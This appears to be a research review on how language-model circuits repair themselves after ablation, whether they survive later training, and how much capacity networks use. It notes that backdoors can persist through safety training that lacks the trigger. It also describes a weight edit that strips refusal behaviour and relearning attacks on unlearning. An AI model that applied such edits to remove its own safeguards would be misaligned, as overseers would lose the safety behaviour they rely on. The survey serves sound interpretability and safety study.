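Rushing and Nanda found that individual MLP neurons do the same. When they ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M, the neuron that contributed most to the repair had usually been lowering the correct token's logit, and after the ablation it lowered it less. On over 40 percent of the tokens where one head in Llama-7B mattered most, a single one of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10 percent of that head's direct effect.

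The later component probably lowers the loss by correcting early predictions that are too strong, which would explain why training keeps both components. If it always subtracted the same share, training could instead shrink the early output to 0.3 and remove the subtraction. But the subtraction seems to depend on context, since the neurons that do most of the repair vary from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16 percent of the tokens tested.

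### Dropout and shared work

Dropout could reward backups directly, because it makes parts of the network go missing during training. But Chinchilla 7B developed self-repair without it.

Self-repair loosely resembles the way models cope with damaged inputs. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers without MLPs on intact number sequences. The models could often still continue a sequence correctly after some of its numbers were blanked out or replaced. After fine-tuning on moderately damaged sequences, a model could still get half its answers right at 90 percent damage, up from 40 percent. Dropout might likewise increase self-repair. Training the same model with and without dropout would test this directly.

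Another possibility is that several heads can do the same job because each is useful on different text. Rushing and Nanda suggest that a model's layers repeatedly improve a guess at the next token. For example, an early component might write a signal that a name is needed. The first head able to supply one would do so, and its output would signal to later heads that a name had been supplied. If an experimenter removed that head, the original signal would remain and a later head would respond to it.

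To test this idea, Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads in GPT-2 small the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups began to move names. They also added some heads' outputs to their own inputs. Some of these heads then contributed less, as we would expect if their output marks the job as done, but others contributed more. Rushing and Nanda call the idea speculative. If it's right, training rewards each head on the text where it acts first, so no head has to exist just in case another fails.

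### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensation has a single explanation, which is that the network already responds to the component before it is removed. They asked four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether short factual statements were true. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, they identified one or two important neurons, which they call the core. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner statement reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 53 to 57 percent.

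They then varied the core's activation gradually. If it is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, let m = (a + a′)/2 be the midpoint and Δ = a′ − a the difference. They set the activation to

m − λΔ/2,

where λ is the dose. A dose of 1 leaves the core unchanged and a dose of −1 gives it the partner's activation. At 0, the core no longer distinguishes the two statements.

Replacing the activation with any value v is then equivalent to a dose of λ = 2(m − v)/Δ. Suppose the core's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. For the true statement, zero ablation is a dose of −2, which goes further than a full swap. If the activations are 6 and 5 instead, zero ablation is a dose of −11. Replacing the activation with an average of 4 gives a dose of 0 for the first pair and −3 for the second. Applying the same ablation to every prompt may therefore disturb the prompts by very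 different amounts, which could explain some of the variation between tokens that Rushing and Nanda observed.

Next, Ahmad and colleagues measured how later components respond. With the core held at a given dose, they replaced a component's activation with its value on the partner statement, where they had adjusted the core in the mirror-image way. The component's contribution, E, is the resulting fall in the model's preference for the correct answer, so a negative value means that the component was opposing that answer. They propose that

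E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here "own" is the component's contribution when the core carries no information about the answer, and γ is its response to the core. If γ is negative, the contribution rises as the core's signal weakens, and they call the component a counterweight. If γ is positive, the component is a relay, which passes on the core's signal. The table shows the fitted lines for two neurons in Mistral.

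| Neuron | own | γ | E at λ = 1 (intact) | E at λ = 0 | E at λ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 31, neuron 8773 | −0.393 | −0.398 | −0.791 | −0.393 | 0.005 |
| Layer 24, neuron 4907 | 0.095 | −0.093 | 0.002 | 0.095 | 0.188 |

The neuron in layer 31 pushes the output away from the correct answer in the intact model. Removing the core's signal halves this effect. A deletion experiment would record that change as a repair of about 0.40, even though the neuron still pushes the output toward the wrong answer.

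The researchers fitted each line using doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at ½ and −½. The typical error was 9 percent of the component's range, and the lines explained between 65 and 91 percent of the variance, depending on the model. Of the 81 components the core could affect, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a slope reliably different from zero. Slopes tended to be steeper where the component's incoming weights more closely matched the core's outgoing weights, which suggests that the connection exists before anyone intervenes.

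The researchers repeated the test on the name-moving circuit in GPT-2 small, using heads 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten of the circuit's other heads come late enough to respond. Seven of them followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, −0.89, which was seven times the next steepest. Two heads barely responded. The tenth, 11.10, had a curved response, which became nearly straight when they controlled head 10.7 along with the core.

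### How much does the dose account explain?

Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so 68 out of 81 isn't an estimate for the whole network. Apart from the GPT-2 test, they studied one question format and only the first word of the answer. The amount of compensation also varied widely. After a full swap of the core in Gemma, a single neuron made up for 17 percent of the loss on true statements and 25 percent on false ones. In Llama, the corresponding neuron supplied less than 2 percent of the remaining preference for the correct answer on true statements.

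The figure of 68 also covers every component whose contribution changed reliably with the dose, regardless of how well a straight line fitted, so it is weaker evidence of linearity than it may seem. A quadratic curve through the same three points cut the squared error at the held-out doses to about a sixth of the straight line's, although the curvature was small. The held-out doses also lay between the ones used for fitting, so they didn't test the fit outside that range. The experiment is good evidence of a smooth, roughly proportional response, but it can't rule out other smooth curves.

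The limited range of doses is a more serious problem for the law. Only 10 of the 68 components stayed on their lines beyond a dose of −1, and ordinary ablation often produces doses outside the range from −1 to 1. Mean ablation of head 9.6 did so for 40 percent of prompt pairs. The law therefore doesn't strictly cover many of the deletions it is meant to explain. Normalization also contributes to repair after deletion, so the claim that compensation has one explanation is too strong.

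### Standing response or dormant backup?

If Gong and colleagues' dormant backups had a threshold, their contribution would stay flat as the main heads weakened, then rise once those heads became weak enough. If the backups were always responsive to the main heads, their contribution would start to rise as soon as those heads weakened slightly.

Gong and colleagues' measurements suggest that the response is gradual. Besides removing the name movers one at a time, they reduced all three heads' outputs together in steps of a quarter. With each step, the average drop in the margin from removing one backup rose almost evenly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. These averages show no sign of a threshold, although averaging over eight heads could hide thresholds at different points.

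The two accounts also conflict less than their names suggest. In Gong and colleagues' simple model, the backup contributes (1 − m)b, where m is the strength of the main head. If we let m vary continuously and treat it as the dose λ, this becomes b − bλ, which is Ahmad and colleagues' law with own = b and γ = −b. A backup can therefore contribute nothing in the intact model and still have a standing response to the main head. The Mistral neuron in layer 24 is very close to this case.

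Gong and colleagues present head 10.6 as a typical dormant backup, because its direct contribution to the margin rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when they remove the name movers. The main analysis by Ahmad and colleagues seems to conflict with this, since it found no reliable slope for this head. But they did find one for all ten heads when they measured contributions under a different convention. The two groups also disturbed different sets of heads and measured different effects, so the apparent disagreement is weak evidence against either account. Ahmad and colleagues accept that some components may respond only to ablation, which their results don't rule out.

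A negative slope also doesn't show why training produced it. It could belong to a component that corrects strong predictions, like head 10.7, or to a head that does less of a shared job when another head has already done it. The GPT-2 backups seem closer to the second kind, because as a group they support the correct name even in the intact model.

Most of the evidence here suggests that the components that compensate for a lost head already do work in the intact model. They respond to normal variation in that head's signal and so affect the output on ordinary text, which means training can strengthen or weaken them. A component that switched on only after damage would be idle throughout training. That a network still works after losing a head is therefore poor evidence that it contained idle spares.

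## Do circuits from earlier training survive later training?

Unlike the components that compensate for a lost attention head, a vestigial circuit may have no effect on the output, because the network is no longer trained on the objective the circuit served. To test whether old circuits survive, researchers train a network on one task, then on another, and look for traces of the first ability.

### Three kinds of survival

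If a network no longer does something it could do before the second stage of training, the old circuit may still run while another component overrides its output. The circuit may instead be intact but inactive because nothing in the current inputs triggers it. Or training may have broken it up, leaving only weights from which further training can rebuild the ability quickly.

| What remains | Can a probe read the old answer on current inputs? | What brings the old behaviour back? |
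|---|---|---|
| A running circuit that something overrides | Yes | Removing the overriding components |
| An intact but inactive circuit | Usually not | Supplying the input or internal signal that triggers it |
| A head start | Not reliably | Retraining, in fewer steps than a control needs |
| Nothing | No | Retraining, in as many steps as a control needs |

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict something from a network's internal vectors. It can use information unrelated to the old circuit, so researchers should also try the probe on a network that never had the ability.

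Relearning tests also need a control, which is a similar model that never had the ability. Suppose the original model regains the ability in 300 steps. If the control takes 3,000, the earlier training left something useful behind. If the control takes 320, the speed comes almost entirely from general knowledge that both models have. The two should also start from the same score, since a model that has only partly lost an ability has less to relearn. Even with a good control, fast relearning only rules out complete loss. The original circuit could be overridden or inactive, or the remaining weights could just give the model a head start.

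### Wrappers around an old ability

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues used networks whose original abilities they knew. They compiled a counting program into the weights of one transformer and trained others on tasks that used strings from an artificial grammar, such as counting a given letter. They then fine-tuned the networks to count the letter "b" instead of "a". In some of the fine-tuning data for the trained networks, every string had one more b than a, so a network could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding 1.

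Networks that had rarely counted b's before fine-tuning largely kept their mechanism for counting a's and added a step to it, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper. When fine-tuning used a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons revived the ability to count a's and damaged the new ability. The researchers searched for neurons with this effect, so selection may explain some of the improvement, but deleting so few neurons is unlikely to create a new counter. Linear probes could still read the number of a's from the intermediate layers, and the compiled transformer still attended to the a's.

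The old circuit was still running, and a few neurons changed its output. The new answer depended on the old circuit, so it wasn't vestigial. Training kept the old count because the shortcut used it.

Jain and colleagues also retrained the networks on their original task, counting a's, which they call reverse fine-tuning. Networks that had often counted b's in their first training could count a's again within 100 to 1,000 steps, while those that had rarely done so took about 3,000. The control, which had first learned to count b's and was now learning to count a's, needed 4,500 steps and succeeded only at the higher of two learning rates. This is strong evidence that the original circuit survived in the first group and much weaker evidence that it survived in the second.

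They repeated the test with small language models that write children's stories. They trained the models to include plot twists on request, fine-tuned them to stop, then trained them to write twists again. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for two of these models and for a control whose first training included no twists.

| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
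|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on stories without twists | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Fine-tuned with randomisation as well | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Control | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The first model's lead is partly due to the fact that it had never fully stopped writing twists. The second started level with the control and still relearned faster, though the control had caught up by the end. The percentages are noisy (another model went from 88 to 50 and then 75 percent), so the exact gaps don't mean much. Probes support the same conclusion. At the lower learning rate, no method of suppressing twists removed a meaningful amount of the information about them, compared with models never trained on twists.

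### A shortcut that fine-tuning left alone

A circuit can also survive because the new data never triggers it. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers on pictures of ten kinds of object. In 60 percent of the pictures, they added a small box whose position indicated the kind of object. They then tried a common way to remove this shortcut, fine-tuning the classifiers on 2,500 pictures without boxes.

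| Accuracy on the original labels, or on the labels the box indicates in the last column | No box | Box in a random position | Box kept, picture replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.7% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Fine-tuning designed to change the mechanism | 74.1% | 73.4% | 8.75% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the classifier did well on clean pictures but followed the box again when one appeared. Relying on a box could not cause errors on pictures without one, so reducing the loss required little change in how the classifier responded to boxes. A backdoored model could likewise keep its hidden behaviour through safety training that never includes the trigger.

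Lubana and colleagues' own method also used pictures with boxes. It trained the network to represent a kind of object in the same way whether or not a box was present, and pushed the weights away from the original solution. To measure that separation, they mixed the old weights θ₁ and the new weights θ₂,

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂,

and checked whether the loss rose as t went from 0 to 1. They conjecture that two networks with such a barrier between them must rely on different features of the input. Ordinary fine-tuning at low or medium learning rates usually produced no barrier, and the networks kept responding to the box.

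Ordinary fine-tuning did change the mechanism in two situations. The first was when the learning rate was high, though Lubana and colleagues warn that this is likely to distort useful features too, making fine-tuning about as demanding as training from scratch. The second was when every picture in the first stage of training had an informative box. Those classifiers had learned nothing about the objects themselves, so they had to develop a new mechanism to classify clean pictures.

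### Are the same attention heads still at work?

Fine-tuning on one subject can improve an older ability without replacing its circuit. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how Llama-7B tracks objects. The model reads a text that lists the contents of seven boxes, then has to say what is in one of them. The researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads for this task. When they replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with that head's average output, the model still scored 66 percent, as high as it did intact.

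A version of the model that developers had fine-tuned on arithmetic scored 82 percent. On their own, the same 72 heads scored 72 or 73 percent in two such versions, while random sets of 72 heads scored about 1 percent. When Prakash and colleagues searched for the circuit again in the arithmetic models, they found 175 heads, including roughly all the original ones, so fine-tuning had added to the old circuit.

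This is good evidence that useful circuits persist, but weak evidence about useless ones, because the model still needed to track objects. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, object that such studies choose tasks the model could already do. They fine-tuned models on maths tasks where the original accuracy was low. Most components stayed in the circuit, and the connections between them changed two to three times as much as the components did. The method probably explains part of this difference, since it counts a component as present if the search keeps any of its connections. Still, finding the same heads before and after training doesn't prove that they do the same thing.

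In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small on sentences with the wrong ending, such as "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five epochs (passes through the data), the margin in favour of the right name had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06. Head 9.9, one of the main name movers, now promoted the repeated name, and the heads that normally oppose the right name now opposed the repeated one.

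The heads in the original circuit had therefore taken on a different function, rather than continuing to run with their output overridden or staying inactive until triggered. When Chhabra and colleagues retrained the model on correct sentences, its performance recovered within a few epochs, and head 9.9 went back to copying the right name, more strongly than before.

They call this neuroplasticity, and the original training may well have left the model a head start. But the main experiments don't compare the corrupted model with one that never had the circuit. Head 9.9 might also be the easiest place to build a name mover, because of its position in the network and the information that earlier layers supply. In that case, training could turn it into a name mover again without any help from the old weights. Fine-tuning the undamaged model on correct sentences also turned head 10.10, a backup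 head, into a name mover, so training can give this role to heads that are merely well placed.

### Behaviour that returns although the edit remains

Most of these experiments ask whether an old ability survives new training. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering*, removed an ability by editing the weights directly and asked whether ordinary fine-tuning would restore it. Earlier work had found a direction d in the residual stream that is associated with refusing harmful requests. If W is a matrix that writes to the stream, the edit

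W′ = W − ddᵀW

stops it from writing anything in that direction. For two of their five models, they used a weaker version that reduced the direction by different amounts in different layers.

The edit cut the average refusal rate from 90 to 6 percent. They then fine-tuned the models on a general collection of questions and answers, about 0.1 percent of which were refusals, and the rate rose to 61 percent. To see whether training had reversed the edit, they measured how much of the matrices' original strength along d had come back:

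ρ = (‖dᵀW_ft‖ − ‖dᵀW_edit‖) / (‖dᵀW_orig‖ − ‖dᵀW_edit‖).

If the strength was 5 before the edit, 0 after it and 0.05 after fine-tuning, then ρ is 0.01, or 1 percent, which is about the average for these refusal runs. The average across all the experiments, which included a second edit that shortened the models' answers, was 0.4 percent.

A low percentage is less surprising than it sounds, because fine-tuning usually changes all the weights only slightly, and small changes can have large effects. The direction of the changes is more informative. Fine-tuning changed the weights 2.9 times as much along d as along a random direction, but those changes were almost at right angles to the ones that would have undone the edit. Fine-tuning therefore probably restored the refusals without reversing the edit.

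Glass and colleagues didn't trace that route, so we don't know whether the models reused an existing circuit or built a new one. As a control, they fine-tuned the unedited models on the same data, and the refusal rate rose only from 90 to 94 percent. But those models already refused most harmful requests, so the comparison can't show how quickly a model that had never learned to refuse would learn it from this data. In the one model that started with a much lower rate, refusals rose from 60 to 79 percent, so the data did make refusals more likely.

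Recovery also varied. After reinforcement learning on a different dataset, the edited models refused only 7 percent of harmful requests. The edit that shortened answers mostly lasted through both kinds of training, except in two models after fine-tuning on questions and answers. Glass and colleagues think recovery depends on how strongly the new data opposes the edit. That seems plausible, but they didn't test it by varying the number of refusals in the data.

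### Facts that come back after unlearning

Unlearning methods are meant to remove the effects of particular data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. A model trained without that data is a natural control for experiments on these methods.

*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) used this control with Llama 2 and a set of facts about invented authors. Models that had unlearned the facts by three common methods recovered them quickly when fine-tuned on them. The control took longer, so the unlearned models must have kept some trace of the facts. The paper's new method resisted relearning better than the other three but not as well as the control.

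Tests give stronger evidence when the new training data doesn't contain the forgotten facts. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content even after fine-tuning on harmless data that doesn't overlap with it. New learning can't easily explain this recovery. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) likewise measures accuracy on held-out questions after relearning. It also compares methods at the same level of forgetting, because a method that removed less would otherwise seem to recover less.

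Some traces of forgotten data can be detected without retraining the unlearned model. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, slightly altered images that classifiers were supposed to have forgotten. These classifiers still recognised some altered images that a classifier retrained without the originals got wrong.

Other results are harder to interpret. In *BLADE* (2026), two unlearning methods did worse after the models were trained for one pass on the forgotten data, but that data contains the answers, so the models may have learned them again. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a counterexample, in which retraining on 20 percent of the forgotten visual data raised accuracy on that data only from 29.3 to 30.6 percent. However, the method's developers ran this test themselves, and one failed attack doesn't rule out that a better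 one would succeed.

### Grokking and the cleanup of a memorizing circuit

Some circuits disappear during later training. In grokking, a network first fits its training examples but fails on new ones, and much later starts to generalise. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how grokking happens in a small transformer that learns to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113.

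At first, the network memorized the training examples. A general algorithm then formed gradually alongside this memorization. It represented the numbers as waves of a few frequencies and combined them with trigonometric identities. The researchers knew which frequencies it used, so they could track the two solutions separately by removing those frequencies from the network's output or keeping only those. The general algorithm was already developing while the full network still failed on new examples. The network failed because the memorizing components interfered with its answers. In the last phase, which the researchers call cleanup, those components disappeared and performance on new examples improved abruptly.

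The sum of the squared weights fell sharply during cleanup, which suggests that weight decay caused the cleanup. Suppose each point added to the correct answer's score requires 1 unit of squared weight in the general circuit and 5 units in the memorizing one. Moving a point from the memorizing circuit to the general one leaves the training loss unchanged and reduces the total squared weight by 4 units. Weight decay favours this shift until the memorizing circuit is gone, and the training loss doesn't counteract it because the general circuit already gives the right answers.

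The evidence for removal is unusually good here because Nanda and colleagues examined the inside of the network as well as its answers. But the task is tiny, and they trained the network for thousands of passes through the same examples with strong weight decay.

### In-context learning that fades

Further training can also weaken a more general solution, such as in-context learning, in which a model uses examples in the prompt to work out an answer. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) trained a small transformer to classify items after seeing labelled examples. In-context learning appeared first. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, it coexisted with a strategy that took the possible labels from the prompt but chose between them using knowledge stored in the model's weights. This second strategy then replaced in-context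 learning.

*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) offers an explanation. The model quickly learns the solution that generalises better, while another solution, which fits the training data more closely, develops more slowly. Small improvements in the slower solution keep lowering the loss, so training strengthens it until it dominates. The loss therefore drives this change, whereas in grokking the loss is already low and weight decay causes most of the change.

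Circuits may also fade because they compete for space. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), in-context learning faded more slowly in models with a wider residual stream, which have more room for both in-context and in-weights learning. Wider models might just be better at in-context learning, but weight decay provides further evidence of competition. Applying it to the MLP layers, which probably store much of the in-weights knowledge, made in-context learning last longer. Weight decay can therefore remove a circuit or protect it, depending on whether that circuit or the one it competes with needs larger weights.

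*An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) found that a model shifted from in-context to in-weights learning when it was trained to classify handwritten characters, but from in-weights to in-context learning when it was trained to predict points on sine curves.

Most of these experiments measure which strategy controls the output, so they are weaker evidence of removal than Nanda and colleagues' results. An old in-context circuit might still run but be outweighed by a competing one. *Competition Dynamics* found late-phase neurons, absent earlier, that encoded specific patterns from the training data. This confirms that a new mechanism had formed, but doesn't establish that the old one was removed.

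### What favours survival or removal?

How long an idle circuit survives depends heavily on the training settings. If the loss has zero gradient with respect to a weight, weight decay multiplies that weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength, so the weight halves after about 0.69/(ηλ) steps. The first two rows below use illustrative settings for a language model, and the third uses those of Nanda and colleagues.

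| Training | η | λ | Steps to halve an unused weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 690,000 |
| Pretraining | 0.0003 | 0.1 | 23,000 |
| Grokking experiment | 0.001 | 1 | 690 |

A fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would shrink an unused weight by only 0.1 percent, while 200,000 steps of pretraining at a constant rate would shrink it to about 0.25 percent of its original size. If its weights served no other purpose, an idle circuit could easily survive fine-tuning but probably not a long stretch of pretraining. Weights in a language model often do serve other purposes, and the loss on other text may then preserve or change them.

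Earlier training also affects how well a circuit survives, because it determines whether two abilities share components. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, taught two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on the examples in the prompt. When both tasks were equally common from the start, the networks that learned them used the second layer's attention for both. When one task dominated early training, the two tasks used largely separate routes, and removing the second layer's attention cut accuracy on one task to about 2 percent but left the other at 99 percent.

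Bruijns and colleagues next trained the networks to refuse one of the tasks. Networks with separate routes mostly kept doing the other task, while those with a shared route often refused both. In both cases, refusal relied on the components that had performed the original tasks. An old circuit is therefore more likely to survive later training if the new task doesn't use its components.

A circuit is most likely to survive later training when the new data doesn't trigger it or the new task can reuse it, especially if training is short and the learning rate is low. It is most likely to disappear when the new data keeps triggering it, another solution fits the data better or reaches the same loss with smaller weights, and training continues long enough for that solution to replace it. If the circuit's behaviour directly conflicts with the new data, training reliably changes the behaviour, but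 it can often do so by using a few neurons to override the old circuit, which stays in place.

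## How much of its capacity does a trained network use?

Later training is more likely to overwrite an old circuit if the network needs that circuit's weights to store something else. How often this happens depends partly on the network's capacity and how much of it is already in use. Researchers measure capacity by training networks on random data, which contains no patterns to generalize from, so a network can predict it only by memorizing it.

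### Filling a model with random data

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small transformers on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Without a model, it takes log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits to specify one token. A compression program that uses a model's predictions needs only −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gives to the right token. If p is ½, the token costs 1 bit, so the model has supplied the other 10. For N sequences, the amount memorized is

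M = 11 × 64 × N − Σ (−log₂ p),

where the sum runs over all the tokens.

A model memorizes a small dataset completely, so the amount it memorizes (M) at first grows with the size of the dataset (N). M then levels off, and Morris and colleagues take its highest value as the model's capacity. One model with 6.86 million parameters memorized 25.1 million bits, about as much information as 36,000 of the sequences contain. Capacity was roughly proportional to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. These measurements are lower bounds, because gradient descent may miss weights that store more.

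Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can store in a usable form. They trained models on short biographies of invented people with random birth dates, birth cities, universities, majors and employers. These facts come to about 47 bits per person. The wording varied in the main experiments, so a model couldn't succeed just by reciting a fixed text. From each model's accuracy, they calculated the fewest bits it must have stored. Models reached about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times.

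### Why do the estimates differ?

Two studies found lower figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) measured 0.785 bits per parameter in two-layer transformers that had to memorize a random label for each random four-token input. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) estimated 0.5 to 1 bit using random sequences of zeros and ones.

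| Study | Data | Times a model saw each item | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | About 57,000 for the model and dataset size above | 3.6 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 1,000 | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 100 | 1 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | Up to 5,000 | 0.8 |
| Nguyen, Norman and Reddy | Random binary sequences | From about 40 to 4 million (12-layer models) | 0.5 to 1 |

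Training is a likelier main cause of Song and Ye's low figure than model size. Their models had only about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters, but a model with 80,000 parameters in Morris and colleagues' experiments stored 3.9 bits per parameter. Song and Ye used strong weight decay and dropout, which make it harder to memorize individual examples, and made far fewer passes through the data. They also counted only the labels, although a network must use some of its weights to tell the inputs apart. They use the figure to compare their own models with one another and don't present it as an upper limit.

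In the experiment with binary sequences, a few sequences appeared extremely often and most were rare. The loss was still falling when training stopped, so these models probably had unused capacity.

These figures therefore describe what a particular training procedure achieves, and the architecture may allow much more. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024) proves that a transformer can memorize N labels with roughly √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the inputs are distinct enough. A million yes-or-no labels would need on the order of a thousand parameters. But those labels contain a million bits, so each parameter would have to hold about a thousand bits, far more than the 16 in a typical model.

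Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that earlier experiments used too little training and hyperparameter tuning. In their experiments, the width a transformer needed to memorize N random facts grew only with the logarithm of N, up to about 50,000 facts. This scaling leaves out the embedding table, which holds a trained vector for every entity and grows with the dataset, so the result doesn't show that a model can store more bits per parameter when all its parameters are counted.

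### Are three quarters of the parameters idle?

At 3.6 bits each, 8 billion parameters could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. They take up 16 gigabytes in the usual 16-bit format, so more than three quarters of the storage seems to be empty, but this doesn't mean that three quarters of the parameters are idle.

This comparison sets a network's capacity against the bits used to store its weights, and every weight may have some unused bits. When Morris and colleagues trained with 32 bits per weight instead of 16, average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. The share of storage in use fell from 22 to 12 percent, although the networks had the same heads and neurons and memorized slightly more. Because this share depends so much on the number format, we can't use it to work out how many components are idle.

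The spare bits are also harder to remove than the ratio suggests. When Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the weights of full models to 8 bits, the models still stored 2 bits of facts per parameter. Rounding to 4 bits reduced this to 0.7, although 4 bits could in principle hold all 2. A better rounding method might have saved more. Because even 8-bit weights can hold 2 bits of facts each, Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that models must store knowledge compactly across all their layers.

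A parameter can also hold facts without being active on most inputs. Allen-Zhu and Li trained mixture-of-experts models in which each token used only 8.8 percent of the parameters. Ordinary models with the same total number of parameters had only 1.3 times the capacity. The parameters that were idle for one token held facts used for other inputs.

Other weights may store little but be needed to retrieve what the rest of the network stores. When Nguyen, Norman and Reddy trained one-layer transformers on one set of random sequences and then on another, the models forgot the first set. Restoring only the old MLP weights raised accuracy on the first set above chance, so the MLP had held much of the specific information. But models trained with their attention weights fixed at zero failed to learn the sequences at all.

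### Does ordinary training fill the space?

A model trained on ordinary text may not reach its maximum capacity. In Morris and colleagues' experiments with web text, models memorized specific passages until they approached capacity. With larger datasets, they memorized less about each passage and relied more on general patterns.

A network with room to memorize its training data may learn a general rule first. Song and Ye trained networks on half of all division problems modulo 113. Memorizing the answers would take about 43,000 bits, which they estimate requires about 55,000 parameters. Some networks larger than this still generalized without memorizing the answers first. At these sizes, learning the rule took less time than memorizing the same amount of random data.

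Large language models seem to run short of room for facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models on facts of varying obscurity. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of parameter count (R² = 0.91), and newer models did not do significantly better than older ones of the same size. This suggests that size limits factual knowledge, but it can't show how much of its capacity any one model uses.

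### Intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension measures how many independent adjustments training needs, whatever the number of bits. The experimenter starts from weights θ₀, picks a random matrix R with D rows and d columns, where D is the number of weights, and trains only the d numbers in z:

θ = θ₀ + Rz.

The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d for which training succeeds. Researchers often count training as successful if the network reaches 90 percent of the performance it would reach if every weight were trained.

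Suppose a network has 1,000 weights and solves its task whenever the weights satisfy ten independent linear equations. The solutions form a 990-dimensional space, and a random subspace with at least ten dimensions will almost certainly intersect it. The intrinsic dimension is therefore 10, even if every equation involves all 1,000 weights, so that none is idle.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 result for RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million parameters. On one task, fine-tuning in just 200 dimensions was enough to reach 90 percent of full performance. Each dimension is a single number that changes a great many weights at once. Like the result Adewuyi and colleagues got by training 1 percent of a model's parameters, this shows how small a change the new task requires, but gives little evidence of how much of the pretrained model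 is surplus.

### Compression and generalization

If a short description is enough to specify a trained network, the network can't have memorized much about its training examples. Compression bounds, such as those that Arora and colleagues derived in 2018, turn this idea into a guarantee about new data. In a simple version, we choose a code for describing networks before seeing the data. If the code describes the trained network in k bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples,

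test error ≤ training error + √((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

With 60,000 training images and δ = 0.05, storing a million weights directly at 16 bits each makes k 16 million and the last term 9.6. The bound is then useless, because an error rate can't exceed 1. If we can compress the network to 10,000 bits, the term falls to 0.24, so the error rate on new images is at most 24 percentage points above the training error.

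The bound gives no such guarantee for a network that has memorized random labels. With ten classes, 60,000 random labels contain about 199,000 bits, and a network that reproduces them all generally needs a description at least that long. At that length, the last term is 1.07. No guarantee is possible, because the old labels don't help predict new ones.

The guarantee applies to the compressed network, so any training errors that compression introduces also count. A useless bound doesn't prove that the network needs all its bits, because a better code might exist.

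### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, measures a solution's complexity by how much the weights can vary around it. Let K(w) be the amount by which the loss at weights w exceeds the loss at the trained weights w*. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights for which K(w) is at most ε. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log(1/ε))^(m−1),

where c is a constant, m is a whole number with a smaller effect, and λ is the local learning coefficient. The table gives three examples with two weights, each between −1 and 1, and w* at zero.

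| Excess loss K | V(0.01) | V(0.0001) | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 0.031 | 0.00031 | 1 |
| w₁² | 0.4 | 0.04 | ½ |
| w₁⁴ | 1.26 | 0.4 | ¼ |

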